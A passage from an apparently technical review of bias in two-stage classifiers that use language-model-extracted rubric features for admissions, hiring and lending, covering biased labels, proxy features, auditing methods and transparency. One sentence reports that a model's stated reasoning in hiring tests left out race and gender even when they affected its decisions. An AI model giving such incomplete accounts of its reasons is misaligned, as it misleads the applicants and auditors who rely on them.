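Isley and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram. An application determines both its embedding and its rubric scores. The rubric scores determine the true score, because the officers look almost only at what the rubric records. The biased label depends on the true score and the applicant's gender, which is also correlated with what people write in their applications. If this diagram is right, the embedding adds no information about the true score once the rubric scores are known, but it does add information about gender, which helps predict the label. A regression that has the embedding will therefore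 use it, and doing so makes its predictions of the true score worse.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Compare a classifier that has all the features with one that has only a few, when both predict the recorded labels as well as their features allow. The difference between their average squared errors, measured against the truth, is

$$\text{error}_{\text{all}} - \text{error}_{\text{few}} = V - 2C$$

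*V* is how much the extra features make predictions vary among people who are identical on the few features. It also equals the amount by which the extra features reduce the error on the recorded labels. *C* is the covariance between that variation and the true labels. If the recorded labels are correct, *C* equals *V*, and the extra features reduce the error on the true labels by *V*. If the extra variation is unrelated to the true labels, *C* is zero and the extra features increase that error by *V*, so a larger improvement on the recorded labels means a larger loss on the true ones.

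Suppose the rubric captures quality perfectly and reveals nothing about gender, but the labels are *b* = 1 point too high for men and 1 point too low for women. A classifier trained on the rubric alone predicts the true score exactly. Adding the embedding reveals gender, so the classifier reproduces the bias and its squared error rises from 0 to 1. Now suppose the rubric misses some real quality with variance *s*, and the embedding captures it. The squared error is *s* with the rubric alone and *b*² with the embedding, because the classifier then predicts quality correctly but still reproduces the bias. Leaving the embedding out is better only if *b*² is larger than *s*, so when the labels are only slightly biased, an incomplete rubric can be worse than an embedding that reveals gender.

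Isley and colleagues' results fit this trade-off. They trained classifiers on random subsets of the rubric classifier's 811 inputs, which include the 396 features, structured data and indicators for missing values. Counterfactual bias stayed near zero even with 81 inputs, but the quality of the admitted class rose with the number of inputs, so having fewer features does not by itself make a rubric good.

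The best evidence from outside admissions concerns the health care algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for need. Using a synthetic version of its data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 predictors and the other on the 128 that remained after they removed demographic details and past spending. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

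For criminal justice, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 felony arrests and of later arrests, but not of undetected crimes, so they simulated those under a range of assumptions. Leaving out whether an arrest took place in a heavily policed area helped if people arrested there were less likely to offend again than others with the same age and arrest record, but hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data don't show which assumption is right. The researchers suggest collecting true outcomes for a small sample, which may be too small to train a classifier but large enough to help choose its features.

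### Where the rubric's protection ends

Isley and colleagues added the same average advantage for every man, whatever his application contained. Real favouritism may be subtler. Reviewers might prefer men only among borderline applicants, or reward achievements that men mention more often.

The researchers simulated the last kind by favouring business, economics and engineering majors instead of men. The rubric classifier still passed the counterfactual test and admitted more women than the embedding classifier did. But the true quality of its admitted class fell as the advantage grew, and eventually fell below that of the embedding classifier's class. The rubric contains those majors as features, so the regression could give them exactly the undeserved weight that was in the labels. (The researchers had exempted these three features from the ridge penalty, which would otherwise have limited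 the effect.)

Biased labels can also make public service count for too little. Suppose its correct weight is 1, women average one point more of it than men, its variance within each group is 1, and no other feature is related to gender. With fair labels, the regression learns the correct weight. With *b* = 1, the labels understate women's scores, and since people with more public service are more often women, the weight falls to 0.6. Women's average advantage from public service then shrinks from 1 point to 0.6. Men who have done a lot of public service also lose points. A counterfactual test does not detect the bias, because the classifier treats a man and a woman with the same record alike.

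The rubric also had an advantage because the officers' scores were the standard for measuring quality. Isley and colleagues built the rubric's features from the officers' scoring guide and consulted the officers again whenever an early model's predictions differed greatly from their judgment. In a real programme with biased reviewers, the same process might add features that explain the reviewers' bias. One of the paper's checks partly answers this objection. For students who enrolled in 2024, the researchers used first-year grades in quantitative courses as the outcome, and artificially raised men's grades and lowered women's. The rubric classifier again selected students with higher actual grades than the embedding classifier did. However, the programme had already admitted all these students, so the check covers a narrower range of applicants.

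The experiment provides the least evidence about upstream bias. Most of the rubric consists of facts from transcripts, such as majors and grades. The text versions of the transcripts contained no names or references to gender, so the researchers left them unchanged in the counterfactual test. Only the 61 features from essays, résumés and letters could respond to a change of gender. Most of these barely moved on average, but some shifted detectably. The researchers used only GPT-5 mini to extract the features.

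A rubric of mostly judged qualities, such as leadership and warmth, could behave differently. If the extractor gave lower clarity scores to people who write in a certain dialect, changing names and pronouns would not reveal it. Hiding group membership would then be a drawback, as it can be with redaction, because even training on fair labels could do little to correct the scores. A rubric that hides group membership therefore suits a programme that trusts its extractor more than its past reviewers.

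### Experts or a language model?

Building the admissions rubric took a lot of work. Isley and colleagues observed the officers as they evaluated applications, joined committee discussions, and checked by hand where the extracted scores disagreed with human ones. They expect future models to automate some of this, but warn that the programme's staff might then stop discussing what should count.

The features experts choose aren't neutral either. This rubric includes the rank of applicants' previous institutions, which may partly reflect family income. But the officers had to put each criterion into words, so people outside the committee can dispute it.

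Many developers already use a language model instead of experts to propose the concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this standard practice when no human supervision is available. Its own procedure keeps concepts that are short, distinct from one another and from the target, and present in the training data. None of these filters tests whether a concept is linked to a protected group.

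For each medical task, Demirel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 40 varied patient records, 20 with the outcome and 20 without, and asked it to write a rubric defining the signals that distinguished them. The resulting features predicted better than those from a rubric the model wrote from the task description alone, though those features still beat the older methods. The example rubrics list the patient's sex, which can be medically appropriate, but in hiring or admissions the same instruction could put a protected characteristic in the rubric. The researchers recommend expert review and separate evaluation of subgroups before clinical use, but they did not test fairness.

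There is some evidence, though only from images, that feature lists written by a language model give lower accuracy than general lists fixed in advance. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared the two on four image models, and the fixed lists gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher. The paper cites earlier work that attributes the weakness of generated lists to spurious correlations and invented associations. The fixed lists were general vocabularies rather than rubrics written by experts for the task, so the comparison is only indirect evidence in favor of expert-written features.

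### Why a search for accuracy finds proxies

Some systems propose features, test how well they predict the labels, and keep the best, as Butler and colleagues did for credit risk. If the labels are biased, this procedure favors features that predict the bias.

Suppose reviewers underrate women by half a standard deviation of true quality compared with equally good men, and their scores are used as labels. One candidate feature, having played rugby, is unrelated to quality but has a correlation of 0.7 with being a man, which gives it a correlation of about 0.17 with the labels. Another has a correlation of 0.15 with true quality, none with gender, and slightly below 0.15 with the labels. A search that ranks features by how well they predict the labels will choose rugby. Testing on new applicants doesn't help, because the same reviewers scored them.

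Late rounds of a search, when the rubric already includes the obvious good features, are the most likely to add proxies for the bias. Ignoring random noise, the bias accounts for only 6% of the variance in the labels at the start, but 24% of the remaining variance once the rubric explains 80% of the variation in quality.

Developers can screen candidate features for links with the group and remove these proxies. According to Ceccon and colleagues, this is a popular way to improve fairness, and policymakers may come to expect it. The screen has to test the whole set of features, and repeat the test when the set changes. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that several features can each fall below the threshold of a proxy test and still reveal the group together, like the 25 weak clues to an applicant's gender.

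A developer could also withhold the labels from the search and let the language model propose features from its general knowledge. The model then can't learn the reviewers' bias, but it may introduce its own. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) had language models choose between people on the basis of risk, using data in which some fields were linked to a hidden group but unrelated to risk. All four models relied on those fields. As the researchers made the fields more predictive of risk in steps, a learning algorithm's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 percentage points, while the language models' reliance barely changed. The models were judging people directly rather than writing rubrics, but a model that relies on irrelevant fields when it judges people might well propose them as features.

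Adding features doesn't reliably make predictions fairer either. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) gave a prompted language model the most important feature and then added up to ten others in order of importance. Predictions from the single feature scored about as well on fairness as those from the longer lists, and sometimes slightly better.

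*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) presents a method that finds several different sets of concepts that predict the outcome and lets a human expert choose among them. The argument for this is that a concept can be predictive without being meaningful, and that a more sensible set may exist. The method found four of the five known concepts that the researchers had built into a set of hospital records. The expert can reject a concept such as rugby in favor of a better one only if someone has made sure that the options include one.

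### Reducing bias in concept bottleneck models

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much named features help when a language model chooses them. The study used 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying and pedalling. GPT-3 proposed objects and places associated with each activity, and automatic filters cut the list to at most 1,976 concepts. CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same embedding space, then scored how well each concept matched each photograph. A single layer of weights predicted the activity from these scores.

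"Bias" here means *bias amplification*. The researchers measured how well they could guess a person's gender from the predicted activity. They compared this with guessing from the correct activities, to which they had added enough random errors to match the classifier's performance.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Bias amplification | After adversarial debiasing: accuracy | After adversarial debiasing: bias amplification |
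|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embeddings | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concepts, few non-zero weights | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Concepts, only the strongest scores per image | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Switching from embeddings to ordinary concepts lowered bias amplification by only half a point and reduced accuracy by 2.6 points. CLIP's own predictions, made without any training on these photographs, had an amplification of 7.12%. Much of the amplification was therefore present before the classifier was trained.

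Concept leakage explains why the names helped so little. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The strongest were relevant, such as a stove and a kitchen, but the 307 weakest together had about as much influence as the top eight. Removing those 307 changed the classifier's answer to "cooking". Tong and colleagues therefore kept only the strongest concept scores for each image and set the rest to zero. This reduced bias and gave better accuracy than limiting the number of weights.

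They then tried deleting suspicious concepts. To find them, they trained the classifier to predict gender. The most informative concepts for men included a necktie, a football and a surgeon and, less obviously, clay and a mat. Those for women included a blouse, a nurse and a receptionist's desk. In one version, they removed the 46 concepts that a language model had rated most biased and retrained the classifier. The bias did not fall, because the retrained classifier got the gender information from other concepts. When they instead kept the old weights and set the suspicious concepts to zero, bias amplification fell by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

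These concepts probably restrict the classifier less than the admissions rubric does. Each score measures how similar an image's embedding is to a concept's, so nearly two thousand scores can preserve most of the information in the image's embedding, whereas a few hundred grades and course names can't reproduce an applicant's essays. Giving features readable names therefore restricts the classifier only if the features' values leave information out.

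*Adversarial debiasing* worked best. It trains a second model to predict gender from the classifier's output, while training the classifier to be accurate and to make gender harder to predict. Combined with the filter on weak scores, it cut bias amplification from the embedding classifier's 8.68% to 6.29%, a 28% reduction, and lowered accuracy from 44.10% to 42.69%. Unlike the filter alone, it needs gender labels for the training images.

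## How is a two-stage classifier audited for bias?

No single test finds every bias in a two-stage classifier. A sensible order is to check the feature values, then test the whole system, then replace one part at a time. In this section, "bias" means a difference between groups in scores, errors or decisions that the applicants' real qualities do not explain.

### Check the scores against human readers

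The master's programme could draw 250 of its 1,000 applications at random, 125 from women and 125 from men, and ask careful readers to score them with the same rubric. The readers should see neither the applicants' names nor the extractor's scores. For each feature, the auditor subtracts the reader's score from the extractor's and averages the differences separately for women and men. Suppose the extractor's clarity scores match the readers' on average for men but are a quarter of a point too low for women.

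Detecting a small bias requires a large sample. If the differences between extractor and reader have a standard deviation of one point, the estimated gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.25, as large as the bias. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require about 770 applications from each group, more than the programme receives in a year.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for comparing errors by group. *Benchmark Illusion* shows this with a simulation of 10,000 patients, in which annotators mark whether a patient's notes mention a bad reaction to a drug. The drug's true effect on the log-odds of a reaction is 1.0. An annotator who gets 15% of the labels wrong at random produces an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator is right 93.6% of the time but misses a quarter of the real reactions among patients who took the new drug and almost none among the others, which produces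 an estimate of 0.37. A third, right 93.8% of the time with the opposite pattern of errors, produces 1.43. The second and third annotators are more accurate than the first, but their estimates are further from the true effect. The same arithmetic applies if the groups are women and men.

The auditor should also compare the spread of the errors, because an extractor can be right on average for both groups and still be less precise for one. This test can detect differences in error between the groups, whatever part of the text causes them. It misses errors that the extractor shares with the readers, who can still notice dialect when names are hidden. It also doesn't show whether the errors change any decisions.

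### What the checked sample can correct

The same 250 applications can correct estimates for the whole pool. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, explain the method for a regression in which a language model supplies the outcome. Suppose men's clarity scores are 0.10 higher than women's on average across all 1,000 applications. The correction is

$$\hat\beta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\beta - \hat\lambda$$

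where *β̂* is men's lead in the extracted scores and *λ̂* is men's lead in the extractor's errors, estimated from the checked sample. Here that gives 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the women actually write more clearly.

Ludwig and colleagues tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250, and estimated how a bill's topic relates to facts about its sponsor, such as party. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Samples of 125 bills gave similar results. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, so the model's labels added information.

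Two other methods, *prediction-powered inference* and *design-based supervised learning*, build a corrected score for each applicant. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give the formula that they share:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(z_i - x_i)$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the reader's score, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the readers scored applicant *i* and 0 otherwise, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that the sample included that applicant. In prediction-powered inference, *x*ᵢ is the language model's own score. Design-based supervised learning first trains a small model on the checked sample to predict the readers' scores, then uses its predictions as *x*ᵢ. Averaged over all the samples the programme might have drawn, the corrected score equals the reader's score. Group averages and regression coefficients based on it therefore have no systematic error, provided the programme sampled at random and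 the readers' scores are the right standard.

Corrected estimates can still have a lot of random error. Wang and Li tested three language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on 4,271 reports of protests with 450 human labels. After correction by design-based supervised learning, the typical error was 4.1 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 4.1 for uncorrected estimates from the same models' probabilities. But in recognising opinion in news sentences, correction cut Qwen3-32B's error from 16.8 points to 11.3. A researcher can't tell whether correction will reduce the error without human labels.

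The correction does not make an individual's score correct. Suppose the extractor gives an applicant's essay a 3 and a reader would give it a 4. A quarter of the applications are in the sample. If hers is one of them, her corrected score is 3 + (4 − 3)/0.25 = 7, on a scale that ends at 5. If it isn't, her score stays at 3. The method guarantees only that her score averages 4 over many possible samples, so an admissions officer can't use either number.

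The programme could instead add 0.25 to every woman's clarity score. But if the extractor underrates half the women by 0.5 because of their dialect and scores the rest correctly, this corrects only the women's average. The underrated women still score 0.25 too low, and the rest now score 0.25 too high.

### Run altered applications through the whole system

The auditor next runs a counterfactual test, putting a male and a female version of each application through the whole process, from the original text to the shortlist, including any summarising step and the rule for missing scores. The average difference of 0.03 in the earlier example could mean that everyone's probability shifts slightly, or that 15% of applicants lose 0.20 and the rest lose nothing, so the auditor should also count how many decisions change. Running some unaltered applications twice shows how often decisions change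 even when the application stays the same.

This test detects any effect of the altered signals, including effects that checks of single features would miss. It can't detect the effects of signals that the rewriting doesn't change, or a weight that is unfair to women and men alike.

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline that resembles commercial recruitment software. A language model first turned each résumé into a structured text with fields such as role, skills and education. The pipeline then used an embedding model to measure how similar each text was to a job description, and ranked candidates by similarity. The test was a worked example with invented résumés, so its results do not describe any product in use.

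Researchers had language models write 100 neutral résumés and nine altered versions of each, and ranked them for five jobs. They computed nine measures for the neutral version and each of the nine alterations, giving 90 results. Of these, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. One of the four came from the neutral résumés, whose ranking did not put suitable candidates near enough to the top.

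The pass marks were fairly lenient. Depending on the version, 8% to 16% of the candidates in a neutral top ten lost their place when everyone's résumé changed in the same way, but this still passed because only 80% had to stay. The altered versions also combined several signals. The one with the least stable ranking described an older woman with a disability, so the test can't show which of age, gender and disability mattered.

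A more serious problem is that the pipeline ranked each version only against other résumés of the same version. For the "older woman with a disability" version, all 100 candidates in the ranking fit that description, so taking the same number of points from each of them would not have changed the top ten. Only the average similarity scores could reveal such a penalty, and they changed by at most 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. To see who would lose a place, an auditor should alter one résumé at a time and leave its competitors unchanged.

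The extraction step may explain why the shifts in similarity were small. The structured text had no field for a name or an age, so extraction may have removed these details. An auditor could check this by comparing the extracted fields across versions of the same résumé.

### Split the gap by feature

An auditor can split the total gap in log-odds by feature, because each feature contributes its own gap multiplied by its weight. The table shows this split for the master's programme, using invented results from the previous tests. All differences are men's scores minus women's.

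| | Weight | Gap in extracted scores | Gap in readers' scores | Gap in extractor's errors | Shift when gender signals change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.8 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Preparation | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Letters | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effect on log-odds | | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Men's log-odds are 0.37 higher on average, and 0.26 of this comes from the extractor's errors. Preparation contributes the most to the overall gap, but the readers see the same difference there. Clarity adds only 0.08 to the gap but is the most biased feature, because the extractor has turned an advantage for women into one for men.

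The last column helps in choosing a remedy. Changing the gender signals reproduces the whole error for letters but only part of the error for clarity. Redacting those signals would therefore remove about 0.14 of the 0.26 error for clarity, and the other 0.12 must come from something else in the essays, such as their style or subjects.

This calculation works for log-odds but not for probabilities, and it can't be used on a decision tree, which has no weights to multiply. It also doesn't check the weights themselves for bias. If the regression gives public service too little weight because it was trained on biased reviewers' judgments, the table won't show it.

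### Swap the extractor and refit

An auditor can also extract the features again with a different language model, refit the regression on the same past decisions, and compare the shortlists. Refitting adjusts the intercept to offset any harshness that a language model applies equally to everyone. The auditor should compare names as well as totals, because two extractors could each shortlist 100 women and agree on only 70 of them.

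Conclusions about groups can depend heavily on the extractor. *Benchmark Illusion* reanalysed a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils, whose essays had been scored by human graders. Eight language models scored the essays again with the same rubric. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 using the graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the graders' estimate, although its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with theirs, compared with 0.73 for the model that agreed best with the graders overall.

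In a second study, about Russian state television, the choice of model reversed the finding. The broadcasts appeared more likely to credit officials for good economic news when some models labeled them, and more likely to blame officials for bad news when others did.

Changing the prompt can have similar effects. Ludwig and colleagues asked five OpenAI models to label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each, and related the labels to share prices. The estimated relationship varied in size and even in sign. A vendor could therefore try prompts until an audit finds no gap. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a human-checked sample removes most of this freedom, because it is used to correct every estimate toward the same human standard.

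If the results change with the extractor, at least one extractor is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Stable results are only limited evidence that the extractors are right, because language models share many of their errors. In the essay study, all eight estimates from the models' scores were between 0.19 and 0.35, below the estimate from the graders' scores, so comparing the models only with each other would have missed this gap.

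### Compare with simpler systems

Comparing the two-stage classifier with one that uses no language model, such as a regression on grades and test scores, helps show what the language model adds. But as in the employment data discussed earlier, the difference between the two systems' gaps between groups does not measure the extractor's bias, so the auditor still needs the readers' scores.

Auditors can also compare the two-stage prediction with the extractor's own verdict on each application. If swapping names changes the verdict but not the prediction, the second stage is keeping that bias out of the decision. However, the earlier mortgage experiment suggests that the two-stage system can still be biased even when the extractor's verdict is fair.

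*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* compared systems in this way for a charity that helps homeless people. The data covered 471 clients, and the systems predicted the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing. The baseline was a random forest trained on a table of facts about each client. The researchers also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same facts written out as text, with and without a language model's summary of outreach workers' notes.

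In the table below, a "gap" is the distance between one group's true positive rate and the overall rate, in percentage points. The groups were men and women, and Black, white and other clients.

| | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 70.2% | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuned Llama with summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| The same, with a prompt stressing past housing | 68.6% | 6.0 | 47.0 |
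| Llama without fine-tuning or summaries | 23.2% | 1.2 | 11.2 |

The summaries cut the average gap by 70% with little loss of accuracy, so text does not have to make predictions less fair. The model in the last row has the smallest average gap, but that is not evidence of fairness, because the model did worse than random guessing among four levels.

The test set was also small, with about 71 people (15% of the clients). Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so it had only about 14 women across four housing levels. Changing the prediction for one woman could therefore move a true positive rate by 25 points or more. This may be why stressing a single feature in the prompt raised the largest gap from 9.7 to 47.0 points while accuracy stayed the same.

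The comparison fits a two-stage classifier only loosely, because Llama made the predictions itself. The random forest's table also included some columns drawn from the same notes, such as whether a client had refused services.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Auditing each stage separately can miss unfairness in the whole system. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that classifiers that are fair in isolation do not necessarily combine into a fair system, and that group fairness measures can be misleading about the combination.

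For example, suppose half the women and half the men score at least 4 for clarity, and the same is true of preparation, so each feature passes a test for equal rates. Suppose also that the men who score at least 4 for clarity are exactly the men who do so for preparation, while among the women the two scores are unrelated. If the programme shortlists people who score at least 4 on both, it takes 50% of the men and 25% of the women. A decision tree could contain this rule, and a logistic regression with a high cutoff can behave similarly.

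Small errors can also add up. If 20 feature scores are each 0.05 points too low for women and each has a weight of 0.4, the classifier's log-odds for women will be 0.4 too low. A sample of 250 applications would be unlikely to reveal any of the 20 errors.

Dwork and Ilvento also show that a fair system can have components that seem unfair. In the earlier worked example, the regression's extra 0.5 for group B looks discriminatory on its own, but it cancels the extractor's error. If the programme later installs an unbiased extractor and keeps the old weights, group B gets half a point too much.

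Testing only the final output is not enough either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on AI in recruitment, concludes that scores for the final output hide failures earlier in the pipeline. It also warns that a system may fill in every field of a résumé correctly and still leave suitable candidates off the list.

### Separate qualifications from proxies

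A gap in decisions may reflect real qualifications. To separate this part from the rest, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divided the effect of gender or race on a résumé's score into

$$\text{total} = \text{direct} + \text{through qualifications} + \text{through proxies}$$

The qualifications were education and years of experience, and the proxies were name and home state. The direct effect of gender, for instance, is how much the average score would change if the women became men but kept their education, experience, names and states.

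Nobody can observe this, so the researchers estimated it from 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations. They drew the details from American population statistics, so that education, experience and names varied with gender, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. Ordinary name-swapping tests break these links. Language models then rated each résumé from 0 to 100 for a job. Some models read the résumés as text and others as images, with or without a photograph.

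Of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and characteristic, 80 used résumés that had no photograph and did not state the person's gender or race. Of those 80, 49 showed a direct effect. In six of the 120, the direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions and nearly cancelled, so an auditor who looked only at the total effect would have missed both. In 53 of the 120, scores depended on both qualifications and proxies. Adding a photograph clearly strengthened the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons.

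The résumés don't state gender, so the model must have inferred it from something else, probably the first name. Yu and colleagues merged variables with many values into broader categories to make the estimates stable. If a broad category doesn't capture everything a name reveals, the remainder may be counted as a "direct" effect of gender even though it comes from the name. It is safer to add the direct and proxy effects and treat the sum as the part that qualifications don't explain.

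The ratings came directly from the language models, but an auditor could apply the same method to a two-stage classifier or to one of its features. The qualifications must then come from a source other than the extractor, because an extracted clarity score reflects both the applicant's clarity and the extractor's error. If the auditor counts the whole score as a qualification, the error is wrongly treated as a legitimate reason for the gap.

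### The trap of adjusting for biased features

The same mistake is easy to make with an ordinary regression. The classifier calculates the log-odds of a place from the extractor's scores alone, so women and men with the same scores always have the same chance. If the programme's auditor regresses the log-odds on those scores and gender, the coefficient for gender is exactly zero, however biased the scores are. Adjusting for the readers' scores instead would give a gap of 0.26, the part that comes from the extractor's errors (assuming that those errors depend only on gender).

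Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this problem *included-variable bias*. Their main example is a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap and hidden the effect of the diploma rule. By the same reasoning, education belongs among the qualifications in *PopResume* only for jobs that need it.

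Leaving features out has its own cost. If men in the pool really are better prepared and the auditor ignores preparation, the gap will look like bias. Jung and colleagues therefore propose to use all the features, but only as far as they predict the outcome that matters. For the master's programme, this could be good first-year grades. The auditor would first predict each applicant's chance of good grades, *μ*, from every feature and from gender. The second step compares shortlisting rates for women and men with the same *μ*:

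$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{shortlist})}{1-\Pr(\text{shortlist})} = \theta_{\text{group}} + g(\mu)$$

Here *g* is a flexible curve, and *θ* is the remaining difference between the groups. If the extractor underrates women's clarity, women will get better grades than their scores suggest. The first step estimates this gap and corrects for it, and the second step then shows that women are less likely to get a place than equally promising men. A third step estimates how much an unmeasured factor could change the result.

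Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. They found that, among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. The disparities were substantially larger than those from a regression that controlled for every recorded feature.

The method requires an outcome that people can measure without bias. The programme has grades only for students it admitted. If it used the reviewers' past decisions instead, the first step would learn their favouritism too.

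Features that a language model extracts from text make the trap harder to avoid because they add so many variables to adjust for. *Are Police Biased?* used language models to include text from more than a million police stops in a regression of each stop's outcome. The text explained much more of the variation than the usual numerical and categorical variables, and including it substantially changed the conclusions about bias by gender, race and ethnicity.

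Controlling for the text of police reports could improve an estimate of racial bias, because the reports may record real differences between stops that earlier studies had to ignore. But the officer whose conduct is in question also wrote the report. If officers describe the same movement as "reaching for his waistband" when the suspect is Black and "adjusting his jacket" when the suspect is white, a regression that controls for the text will treat the two stops as different, and part of the bias will disappear from the estimate. Real differences between stops and biased descriptions can both change the coefficient for race, so we cannot tell from the change alone which one caused it.

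Abrams and Choi, in *Prose and Cons*, trained models on 41,332 stops that attorneys had assessed, and their best one recognised illegal stops from the officers' accounts with over 90% accuracy. Even a more accurate model would still rely on those accounts, so it would not settle whether they are slanted. Checking that would require comparing a sample of them with a separate record of the same stops, such as video, just as the programme's readers go back to the original essays.

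## Does a transparent last stage expose upstream bias or hide it?

A transparent last stage can expose upstream bias or hide it, depending mainly on whether people can check the feature values against the original text. "Bias" in this section means unequal treatment of groups, wherever in the system it arises.

### What a reader can inspect

Someone checking a decision may ask to see the rule, its inputs, or how the system produced those inputs.

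| | Readable features | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Named weights and a cutoff | Thousands of weights without names |
| The inputs | Scores that people can compare with the application | Numbers with no stated meaning |
| How the system made the inputs | Not visible | Not visible |

Logistic regression by itself shows only the information in the first row. Applicants can see their own scores only if the programme stores and shares them. No regression can show the information in the last row, because the extractor produces the scores before the regression runs. A record of the prompt and model version lets someone repeat the extraction but doesn't explain why an essay got a 3.

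### The case for exposure

An applicant to the master's programme who scores 3 for clarity, 3 for preparation and 4 for letters has a probability of 0.45, so the programme rejects her. The weights show that a 4 for preparation would have raised it to 0.69. If the extractor overlooked two statistics courses on her transcript, she can point them out, and the programme can correct that score and recalculate. If a language model had simply rejected her, she would have no specific claim to refute. Asking the model for its reasons might not help either, since the reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests left out race and gender even when they affected the decision.

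*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) makes the general argument for simple models in high-stakes decisions. The reasons given for a simple model's decision are the ones that produced it, so people can understand and dispute them. After-the-fact explanations of a complicated model are often incomplete or misleading.

Named features also make it clear what counts as an error. A value such as "three years of experience" is right or wrong, so careful readers can estimate how often it is wrong for women and for men. If a programme finds a bias in its letter scores, its staff can score the letters themselves, keep the other scores and the weights, and calculate exactly whose decision changes.

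All this requires access to the model, which owners may not want to give. Zhong and colleagues point out that a rival could reconstruct a lender's model from its explanations, and they designed a method for giving truthful reasons while revealing as little as possible. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. Using this method, it might tell a 19-year-old that it refuses people who earn less than 5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is true, but she could easily conclude, wrongly, that her age mattered.

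### The case for concealment

Suppose the programme adds "professionalism, 1 to 5" to its rubric, and the extractor gives lower scores to essays with traces of a dialect. The classifier then applies a neutral-looking weight to those scores, and the bias leads to rejections, as it did with the biased clarity scores. Critics call this laundering because the system turns a biased judgement into a respectable-looking number.

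In the extreme case, the rubric has a single feature called "overall suitability". Anyone can read the regression's one weight and intercept, and they accurately show how it reached each rejection, but the language model has in effect ranked all the applicants itself. Splitting that judgement into "professionalism", "maturity" and "promise" makes the table of weights longer but no more informative. A readable last stage therefore does not show that the whole system can be inspected.

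Burning Cost, a blog about insurance pricing, describes how this could happen to car insurers. An insurer asks GPT-4 to score 3,000 car models for "sporty driving likelihood". GPT-4 learned about cars from journalism and online forums, so its scores may reflect the age, gender and ethnicity of each car's typical owner. The example is hypothetical, but the blog anticipates that real insurers might defend such a feature by saying it predicts past claims. A feature can predict claims and still be a proxy, like rugby in the earlier admissions example.

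Readable scores can also make a decision look easier to contest than it is. An applicant can't prove that she deserved a 4 for professionalism the way she could prove that she took a statistics course. She doesn't know which sentences lowered her score or how the extractor scored similar essays by other people.

The argument that a transparent last stage exposes upstream bias fits the ten features in Butler and colleagues' credit-risk experiment well, because a credit officer can check them against the borrower's file. The argument that it hides bias fits a feature like professionalism better. A two-stage classifier shows more than a language model's verdict alone does, but it could still do harm if people trust it more than it deserves.

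### Do people notice a proxy?

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people notice bias. Their 350 online participants judged whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with help from a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The loans came from a real lending website, but the researchers invented each borrower's gender and university.

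Each participant judged ten borrowers, and the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. Some participants saw each borrower's gender, while others saw the university instead, with women's colleges serving as a proxy for gender. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. A two-stage classifier with readable features could produce the same kind of chart.

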